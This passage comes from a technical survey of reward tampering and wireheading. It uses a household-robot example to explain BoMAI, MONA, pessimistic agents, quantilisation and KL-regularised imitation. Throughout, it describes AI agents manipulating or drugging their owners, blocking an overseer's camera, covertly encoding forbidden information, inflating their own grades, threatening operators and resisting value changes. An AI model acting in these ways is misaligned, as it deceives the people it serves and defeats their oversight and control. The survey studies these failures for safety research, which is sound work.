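But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and in many cases it is. In the example of the flat, the robot won't persuade its owner to like clutter, but it will stop tidying once somebody else has persuaded them.

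The designer has to supply the default. The most principled choice is to predict how the delicate part would develop under a trustworthy policy. Rougher options are to write a rule for how it usually changes, or to hold it fixed. Beyond a single step, these path-specific effects can't be determined from experiments alone, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. For a person, the designer has to model how her standards would have developed if the robot had behaved differently, which nobody can observe.

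The method also removes only the motive to influence the human, so the system may still do so by accident. It is safe if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but they didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. Similarly, a year in a spotless flat might make the owner intolerant of guests, even though the robot never tried to change her.

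### Learning a reward that actions cannot influence

A robot that always uses its current standards can't prepare for what its owner may tell it later. Everitt and Hutter describe two designs that can, both based on Armstrong and colleagues' proposal for uninfluenceable learning.

**Direct learning** is a form of value learning in which the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ is the unknown goal and the owner's feedback is the evidence. It removes the arrow from feedback to reward, so feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has a reason to make the feedback more informative, but not more flattering. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible.

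An agent that wants information can still cause harm, and Everitt and Hutter mention one that interrogates the user by force. The bigger difficulty is that the designer must supply the likelihood, a rule for how probable each piece of feedback is given each thing the user might want. The agent can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes what the user wants.

The 2019 version gives an example with an expert, who truthfully reports what the user wants, and a fool, who always says "rock". The expert has already said "diamond", and the agent has two actions left. Each attempt to find a diamond has a one in four chance of success, so two attempts have an expected reward of 0.5. An ordinary agent can instead get a reward of 1 by asking the fool and then picking up a rock, which always succeeds. A direct learner won't do this if, under its likelihood, the fool's answers are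 uninformative. If the designer gives the fool and the expert equal credibility, the agent may consult both and average their answers.

Once the agent has persuaded its owner, her scores are partly informative and partly unreliable. Direct learning can handle them only if the designer can specify how much they still reveal after an argument, a threat or a glass of wine. Everitt and Hutter point out that feedback the agent has corrupted doesn't fit the common assumption that people choose roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want. Direct learning also assumes a single, fixed $\Theta_*$.

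With **counterfactual feedback**, the agent uses the reward function that its owner's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a harmless policy, such as staying on its charger. Her actual feedback has no causal effect on the reward and serves only as evidence of what she would have said under that policy. The designer has to supply the harmless policy, and the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict the owner's feedback under it.

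In the ten-evening example, the friend would have convinced the owner even if the robot had stayed on its charger. The robot therefore plans to tidy for five evenings and then leave the mess, for a total of 7.5. If it persuaded her on the first evening, it would lose that evening's 0.6 and gain nothing, because persuading her can't change what she would have said if it had stayed on its charger.

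Of these designs, this one deals best with an owner who can be persuaded, but it can also lead the robot to ignore her instructions. Suppose she catches it cleaning the piano with steel wool and tells it to stop. The robot may ignore her, because she would never have mentioned the piano if the robot had stayed on its charger. As a safeguard, Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its own learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the owner from replacing that process with one that follows her latest instructions.

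### Rewards computed from beliefs

The remaining kind of tampering is with the inputs, such as putting the photograph over the camera. If some fixed plan reliably does the task, a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations can in principle prevent this by rewarding only that plan. But a designer who knew the plan could just program it in.

A more practical option is Hibbard's method, which computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Reward then no longer depends directly on observations, so the photograph increases it only if it also fools the robot.

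Everitt and Hutter point out that further training can change how an agent stores its beliefs, so that the reward function no longer reads them correctly. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the flat is tidy and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If it later stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behavior. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist improvements to its model of the world, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to. For both kinds of agent, the designer must supply a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

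None of this protects the owner, because a robot that has drugged her into satisfaction is quite correct to believe that she is satisfied.

### When is it wrong to change someone's mind?

This section has so far assumed that the robot should gain nothing from any change in its owner's standards. A robot designed that way has no incentive to teach her either, except where teaching happens to help with something else. Yet she might be grateful if it showed her the mould behind the wardrobe, even though she would give lower scores afterwards.

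Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if her reward functions develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. By this definition, showing her the mould and wearing her down are both influence. One of their eight objectives allows only policies that have no such influence. Under that objective, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

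They also show that an AI can change a person's mind without aiming to. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial wishes encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him. It gains nothing from his change of mind, which is a by-product of giving him what he asked for. Scoring by a person's initial wishes therefore removes one reason for an AI to change her mind, but it doesn't ensure that her mind stays the same or that she will be glad of the result.

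Another example shows why no formula of this kind can separate good influence from bad. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her, or at least that it might be right to. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same states, actions, ratings and transitions as the case of Bob, whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, so any rule that uses only that information must treat Bob and Diana alike.

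Their own proposal avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every reachable } \theta$$

From the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for some selves and worse for none. This rules out Bob's conversion, but it is extremely cautious. In the flat, ten evenings of tidying are worth 6 by the owner's present standards, and leaving the mess is worth 1. By the standards she would have after persuasion, tidying is worth 3 and the mess 9. Tidying therefore fails the test because she could be persuaded, even if nobody ever persuades her. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only policy left, and suggest that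 designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this makes alignment trivial. They argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, since people partly form their preferences by acting, using tools and answering questions. Even the wording of a question can change what people prefer. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If Kanwal and Tran are right, a robot that only asks its owner what she wants is still influencing her, which makes it harder to specify a harmless policy for the counterfactual design.

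Kanwal and Tran would let an AI influence people, but would limit two things: the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and how much she would regret the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. These limits would rule out getting someone hooked on something she later wished she had avoided, but they would allow thorough persuasion. By her final standards, the persuaded owner rates the persuasion plan at 8.1 and ten evenings of tidying at 3, so she has no regrets, and her wants and values may agree perfectly. The objection to the robot's plan then depends on Kanwal and Tran's further requirements that people's beliefs stay grounded in evidence and that manipulation stay within bounds.

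Those requirements concern how a change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It argues that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. An owner who accepts clutter after thinking about how she wants to spend her evenings may give the same scores as one who is too tired to argue.

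A designer could try to show in the diagram how her opinions are influenced, with one arrow from good evidence and another from pressure, and remove only the second. Somebody would still have to decide which evidence was fair, because a robot can mislead her with true statements, for example by showing her ten articles in praise of clutter and none against it.

The comparison with inaction also gets harder once many people have such systems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose values change together. The friend who persuades the owner that clutter is homely may have got the idea from their own household robot.

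## Can short horizons or caution keep the agent from taking over the signal?

A designer can leave the reward in the owner's hands and restrict what the robot will do to get it, either by making it plan only a short time ahead or by making it wary of anything new. Hutter co-wrote a proof for each approach. The short-horizon proof concerns a computer sealed in a room, and its guarantee applies to the world outside the room but not to the person inside. The guarantee in the proof about caution covers manipulation of both people and equipment, but only kinds that have never happened before.

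### Planning only a few steps ahead

If the agent's horizon is short, a slow scheme is worth less to it than doing its task. In the example where the robot can spend an evening persuading its owner that clutter is homely, persuasion is worth $0.9(m-1)$ over $m$ evenings, while tidying is worth $0.6m$. These are equal at three evenings, so a robot that plans two evenings ahead will tidy, and one that plans four or more ahead will persuade her.

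The same limit rules out useful work whose benefits come later. If sorting the cupboards takes two evenings at a score of 0.3 and raises every later score to 0.8, it is worthwhile only if the robot plans over more than five evenings, so a robot with a horizon short enough to prevent the persuasion will never sort them.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent quick schemes. Flattery can work within a minute, and the agents in Aslanides's mazes went for the tile that altered their reward even though they planned only six steps ahead. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* therefore combines a short horizon with a locked room in a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

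### The agent in the sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door. A human operator sits inside, reads the agent's text on a screen, and types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for the $m$ steps of an episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

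In each episode $i$, the agent chooses its plan to maximise the reward of that episode alone:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\big[\,r_{(i,0)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}\,\big]$$

Here $\hat\nu$ is the agent's most probable model of the world at the start of the episode. AIXI averages over all its models, while BoMAI plans as if this one were certain.

The argument for safety is that the agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and the operator has given all the rewards. Even an agent that knew exactly how to take over the world could not increase those rewards by doing so.

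Cohen and colleagues point out a flaw in this, which is that the rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and memory can change. The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting something, after leaving the room, that ended with somebody altering the memory cell that holds its reward. Locking the door therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity between approval and signal, which here is between the reward the operator gives and the reward the memory holds.

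The proposed solution is a prior that favours the harmless model. Each candidate model is a program with two working memories, one limited and one unlimited. During an episode, it can use only the limited memory. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited one but cannot output rewards. If a model's rewards for this episode depend on what the operator does after leaving, it must therefore compute those later events in the limited memory. If they don't, the model can put off simulating the outside world until the episode ends.

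The prior then penalises use of the limited memory, multiplying a model's weight by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 for each extra cell. A model that needs ten more cells than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely with $\lambda = 0.5$, and $10^{20}$ times less likely with $\lambda = 0.01$. Even a small lead would be enough while both models predict the same rewards, because BoMAI considers only the most probable model and so has no reason to test the others.

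### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on any outside events that the agent's actions in that episode help to cause. They prove that

$$\lim_{\lambda \to 0}\; P\big[\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\big] = 1$$

"Asymptotically unambitious" means that, by choosing a harsh enough penalty, the designers can make the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as they like. An agent that plans with a benign model expects to gain nothing from power outside the room.

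The theorem does not specify when that episode occurs. For the time before it, there is only an informal argument that the agent will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, especially since people can show the agent early in training what an open door does, but nobody has proved it.

The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's candidate models, so the agent has to simulate the whole world alongside many others, which no real computer could do. The room must also be sealed. The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around each inner box and a metal cage to block radio waves. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. According to the paper,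 the operator's risk compares favourably with a coal miner's.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The paper mentions this in passing, as an assumption behind all results in computer science, but it matters more in a theorem about tampering. If a fault had ever changed a stored reward, the agent would have evidence for the memory hypothesis, and that evidence might outweigh a fixed bias against it.

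The least certain assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. To test the general idea, Cohen and colleagues took ten standard simulated tasks and recorded the width of the smallest neural network that did better than average on each. Larger tasks tended to need wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum described by three numbers to 400 and 1,600 units for two walking robots described by 24 numbers each. But the networks for the two walking robots differ fourfold in width even though the tasks' descriptions are the same size, so something other than size matters too. The experiment also compared ten unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption concerns one world with and without some extra detail. The paper presents the figures only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

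### Can the agent still manipulate the operator?

BoMAI can manipulate the operator, and the theorem does not rule this out. The operator is inside the room, so a model counts as benign even if it predicts higher rewards for flattery, lies or threats. The operator is there because some tasks, such as judging an argument, need a human to score them. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the operator's presence is not a safety measure.

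Suppose the owner of the flat asks BoMAI how to get rid of the mould behind her wardrobe. She would give a reward of 0.6 for the right answer, which is expensive and dull, and 0.9 for a wrong answer that sounds clever. So the agent gives her the wrong answer, and she leaves the room and follows it.

The design does remove any incentive to earn her trust over many episodes and exploit it later, because the agent gives no weight to reward from later episodes. A robot would plan 200 steps of good service before seizing the signal only if its horizon covered both.

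Cohen and colleagues do not consider deception in the room dangerous, because people can correct it by trial and error. Someone who finds a fault in one of the agent's answers can ask it in the next episode for the best case against its new proposal, and so learn to judge its answers better. This works for faults that somebody eventually notices. The agent also has no incentive to harm anyone outside the room, which makes a disastrous answer less likely, but it has no incentive to avoid one that sounds good.

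They worry more about blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer when the operator understands the threat, but the agent could falsely claim that the damage is already under way, and that would work on any operator who believed it.

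Two variants of the design aim for true answers rather than convincing ones. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces the reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of each episode, the operator states a probability $c$ that some event will happen, and the agent scores $\log c$ if it does and $\log(1-c)$ if it does not. If the agent talks the operator into 90 per cent confidence, it scores about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't, so misleading the operator can sharply lower its score. This agent would still need the room, because outside it the best way to raise the score would be to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

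How much ability BoMAI loses depends on the task. A human mentor, who is not the operator, takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that the mentor takes over falls to zero. They expect the agent's reward to be far higher than the mentor's in practice. But BoMAI can only exchange text with a person in a sealed room. It could advise the owner about housework, but a robot that tidied her flat would be acting in the outside world during the episode, so the safety argument would no longer apply.

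### Short horizons with farsighted approval

A less drastic design keeps the short horizon but lets a person supply the foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate before anybody sees the result. A robot trained this way would sort the cupboards if its owner expected that to help.

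A proof using a causal influence diagram shows that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. In one experiment, the agent should push one box into a hole on a grid, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but agents that looked one step ahead did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

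The method fails if approval depends on what actually happens. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on them. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. When approval came from running a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems sensible, and an agent can exploit that too. Although the agent has no reason to wear its owner down over a month, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

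*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the camera experiment, explains why the design needs both a short horizon and human approval. An agent with a short horizon can still stumble on a hack that gives immediate reward, and an agent that plans many steps ahead can influence the person who gives approval.

The drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. A program trained by this method would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

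### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, leave the horizon long and change how the agent handles uncertainty. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best:

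$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

An agent like this would rarely try anything, so it also has a mentor, such as a professional cleaner who can operate the robot remotely. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin under these models, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every plan has a worst case of 0.

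Cohen and Hutter apply this informally to wireheading, with one model in which reward follows the key and another in which it follows the operators' satisfaction. The paper gives no figures, but the household robot can supply some:

| Action | Reward if it follows the key | Reward if it follows her satisfaction | Average at equal odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the flat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
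| Press the key itself | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Drug the owner until she is content | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we set the drug aside, an agent that averages over the models would not seize the key outright. But it would gain by pressing the key once to see what happens, provided the trial is safe and the horizon is at least four steps. The pessimistic agent never runs the trial because its worst case is the satisfaction model, in which it would lose 0.7 and learn nothing it could use.

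This protection lasts only while the satisfaction model stays in the set. If the two models start with equal odds, one mistyped score that favours the key model by a factor of 50 raises its probability to 98 per cent. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent then considers only the key model, so it takes the key. With $\beta = 0.99$, two such errors are needed to produce the same result.

Another weakness is that Cohen and Hutter assume wireheading would leave the operators dissatisfied. That is reasonable if the agent seizes the keyboard, but not if it drugs its owner. Both models predict full reward for using the drug, so by this reasoning even the most pessimistic agent would choose it.

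### Respecting precedent

The paper's main theorem is much stronger than its argument about two models. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot drugging its owner. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model before $E$ happens. If it is in the set, the worst case of any action that causes $E$ is 0, so the agent picks something else or calls the mentor. The theorem is

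$$P\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world and $c_E$ is the weight of the punishing model relative to it.

Leike and Hutter used the same threat of zero reward to make AIXI obey an arbitrary policy, but their agent had to assign nearly all of its belief to the threat. Here the agent needs to assign it only slightly more than $1-\beta$. The designers also don't have to describe $E$, think of it, or write a program that recognises it, although some program within the agent's limits on time and memory must be able to recognise $E$ from the history.

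This proof applies to tampering with the owner as well as with the sensor. A program could recognise drugging her, threatening her or bridging the contacts from what the robot has done and seen, and if none of these has ever happened, the theorem applies equally to all three.

But the required pessimism is extreme. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, and the punishing model takes ten more bits to describe than the true one. Suppose also that a long period under the mentor has raised the true model's weight to 0.1. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, $1-\beta$ must then be below about one in a million. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards never fall below some small positive number, so the owner could not give a reward of 0 to show her displeasure.

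The word "first" in the theorem matters more for deceiving people than for tampering with equipment. A mentor who works as a cleaner and would never drug anyone has quite possibly pushed laundry under a bed or praised a lamp they found ugly. Once the mentor has done such a thing, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from doing it.

The agent may even flatter its owner more often than the mentor did. In an example from Cohen and Hutter's paper, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. They prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is, and they welcome this as a sign that it can improve on its mentor. The same proof applies if heads stands for flattering the owner and tails for telling her the truth.

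The agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the chance that it calls the mentor falls to zero, though the theorems don't establish how fast. Cohen and Hutter expect it to do somewhat better than a human mentor, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent certain to be real. An agent that needs 99.9999 per cent certainty could use far fewer of these patterns.

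### Staying close to a person the owner trusts

An agent that only imitates a trusted cleaner isn't pursuing reward, so it has no motive to take over the reward signal. But it can outperform the cleaner only by luck. Quantilisation is a compromise, applied here to the cleaner's possible actions rather than to states. The agent ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by how likely the cleaner was to take it. If the cleaner would take an action with probability $p$, the agent takes it with probability at most $p/q$.

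With $q = 0.01$, the robot does about as well as the cleaner would on the best evening in a hundred. If the cleaner would bridge the receiver on one evening in a million, the robot does so on at most one in 10,000, so the risk over 1,000 evenings could still reach nearly 10 per cent. If the cleaner flatters the owner on one evening in twenty, $p/q$ is 5, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1, and the robot may flatter her every evening.

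Developers of language models commonly use a related method, in which the system pursues reward but is penalised for diverging from a trusted model. The penalty, called KL divergence, measures how much evidence the system's behaviour would give an observer that the trusted model had not produced it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, including Hutter, 2024) shows that this can fail badly when the trusted model is only a learned imitation of people.

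An ideal imitator can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen. One of its candidate programs behaves exactly like the cleaner until some new event, say the first evening with both a power cut and a visitor, and from then on does whatever brings the most reward. If this program is 30 bits longer than an accurate description of the cleaner, its weight stays at least $2^{-30}$ times that of the accurate program until the event occurs. The robot can then pursue reward for the rest of its life, using about 30 bits of divergence in total. The pessimistic agent is safe because it considers the same kind of model, one that fits the past perfectly and departs from it after something new. The model makes that agent cautious, but an agent with a divergence budget can use it to pursue reward without exceeding the budget.

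More training data helps very slowly. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, and a separate program rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). With 20 nats, it used much of this allowance early on and then said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence was a safe source of reward. Another language model compared the transcripts and chose the original teacher 89 per cent of the time.

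The test confirmed that a small budget can produce a lasting switch to simple behavior that few real teachers would show. The theory also assumes that the behavior with the highest reward is generally simple, which the test didn't confirm.

Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the cleaner would give it, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask for help. With three such models, the result might look like this:

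| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wash up | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.299 | 0.09 |
| Press the reward key | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.21 |

If the true description of the cleaner is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the cleaner would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the cleaner, and it rules out any action the cleaner would never take.

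The drawback is that the robot has to stop and ask. It asks less and less, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but the probability could fall as slowly as $t^{-0.4}$ after $t$ actions, which is 4 per cent after 3,000. Cohen and colleagues expect performance that is "decently-superhuman" at best, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator. Even a perfect imitator would be only as honest with the owner as the cleaner is, so if the cleaner tells her that the flat looks lovely whenever she seems tired, the robot may do the same.

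## Does the argument apply to AI systems trained on human ratings?

AIXI chooses its actions to get reward. Training uses reward to change a model, and the changed model may not have reward as a goal, so the argument about AIXI doesn't automatically apply to it. Even so, a model without that goal may still manipulate the people who rate it. In experiments, language models trained on simulated users' approval learned to deceive and manipulate those users, and they could have learned this without having reward as a goal. There is less evidence of trained models tampering with the reward signal. But by 2026 researchers had found a model that kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded.

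In the usual method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the model to give answers with high predicted ratings more often. After training, the model may never receive another reward. A household robot trained this way might tidy the flat out of something like habit or because its goal is to get high scores, and its behavior during training could look the same either way.

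### Is reward the goal?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward will probably not be the main goal of a system trained on human ratings. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He accepts that AIXI is one, and that it would kill its users and wirehead forever unless its reward were something like a constant. But he considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that produces agents more and more like AIXI.

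His argument starts from what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods he has in mind, each reward changes the network like this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the average of recent rewards. If the average is 0.5 and the robot tidies, a reward of 0.8 makes tidying more likely and a reward of 0.2 makes it less likely. The update uses the reward only after the robot has acted, whereas AIXI's expectimax rule uses predicted rewards to choose the action. The update doesn't require the network to predict or even represent rewards.

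Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button has this effect. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has never strengthened any thought about getting the button pressed.

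Training selects for models that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people who care only about that. Turner also sets aside the theorems that guarantee a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour, because their conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

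Turner also differs from Hutter on why most people avoid hard drugs. In Turner's view, people come to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and avoid wireheading because it would change them in ways that conflict with those values. Similarly, a robot that had come to care about putting rubbish away would not press the button, because doing so would train it to care about something else. AIXI doesn't come to care about particular things, so it can't be protected from wireheading in this way.

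The protection doesn't keep the owner in charge either. In a footnote, Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The owner would then face the same resistance as with a fixed utility function, but nobody would have chosen the values the robot was protecting.

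Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behavior directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. He also said he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. That is a large gap, because a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before it receives its first reward. It can therefore produce thoughts about them from the start, and training can strengthen the ones that lead to high scores.

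Other replies concern the learning method. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents that finish training before anyone uses them from agents that, like people, keep learning while they act. A robot that keeps learning from its owner's evening scores is the second kind, so any trick that happens to raise a score can still become a habit.

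### An agent that wants the button pressed

Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, describes an agent that would want its reward button pressed. The agent plans using a model of the world, and its value function learns from experience how promising each situation is. The programmers connect its reward to a button on a wall. They first let the agent learn about the world, for example from videos, and turn off competing drives such as curiosity. Then somebody presses the button a few times while the agent watches. Because a press comes just before every reward, the value function learns to rate presses very highly, and the agent starts planning ways to get more of them.

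A policy-gradient update strengthens actions that the agent has already taken, whereas a value function rates situations, and a planner can search for any way to reach a highly rated one, including ways it has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who, after one delicious meal at a restaurant, can skilfully arrange to go back even if roadworks have changed the bus routes. By the same reasoning, an agent with a value function and a planner can consider threatening people without ever having been rewarded for it.

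For a while, the arrangement could be very useful. Byrnes imagines giving the agent $100,000 and promising to press the button if, after a year of checks for anything illegal or underhand, he can withdraw $1 billion from the same account. This works only until the agent can brainwash him, kidnap his children or steal the button. He calls the idea a terrible plan but expects people to be tempted by it.

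An agent that gained control might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. Byrnes cannot say which, because that depends on how the value function rates situations the agent has never encountered. Either way, the agent has a motive to influence the controller as well as to seize the equipment. Unlike AIXI, it values the button press rather than the number that arrives. If somebody cut the wire behind the button, the agent might keep seeking presses until the lack of reward lowered the value it assigned to them.

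Byrnes considers hiding the button, so that the agent gets a reward after a good email without seeing any sign that a person approved. If the agent never saw a button press, it could not become attached to one, and it might then find sending good emails satisfying in itself. He still expects such an agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

A commenter doubts that the attachment would last, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replies that addicts have other drives that compete with the craving, and that in his scenario the programmers have turned those off. This is a fair answer, but it narrows his conclusion, because an agent with many sources of reward might not become so single-minded about one button.

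Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn as brains do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that today's language models produce an output almost entirely because a person would have written it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like agent would produce it as part of a plan that its rewards had led it to want. How far imitation still explains a language model's output presumably depends on how much reward training the model has had since it learned to imitate people.

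### A model that grades its own work

AIXI's behavior follows from its definition, so experiments on trained models can't settle what it would do, but they can show whether training leads to the behavior AIXI would choose. A model trained on ratings could in principle get unearned reward either by tampering with the rating system or by influencing the people who control it. Cold Takes' appendices to *Without specific countermeasures* describe a hypothetical model that edits the rating software so that a thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up, or that bribes an employee to change its rewards.

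*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests the signal route in its simplest form. In it, David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three kinds of training, each 500 rounds long. In the first, the reward was an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

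When Llama wrote summaries for the outside reward, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When its own grade counted toward the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 and accuracy fell to about 0.05. Its grades were on average 0.92 higher than its accuracy, but they were 0.55 too high even when they had no effect on the reward, so more than half of this inflation may be ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral still scored 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can do its task and also raise its own reward.

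Africa and Ting also prove that this is the best policy under certain assumptions. Suppose an action that gives the maximum reward of 1 is always available, and honest work gives at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Then choosing that action is better than honest work by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however the agent discounts the future. Because the action must always be available, the proof, unlike Hutter's survival argument, does not cover hacks that kill the agent or prompt somebody to switch it off.

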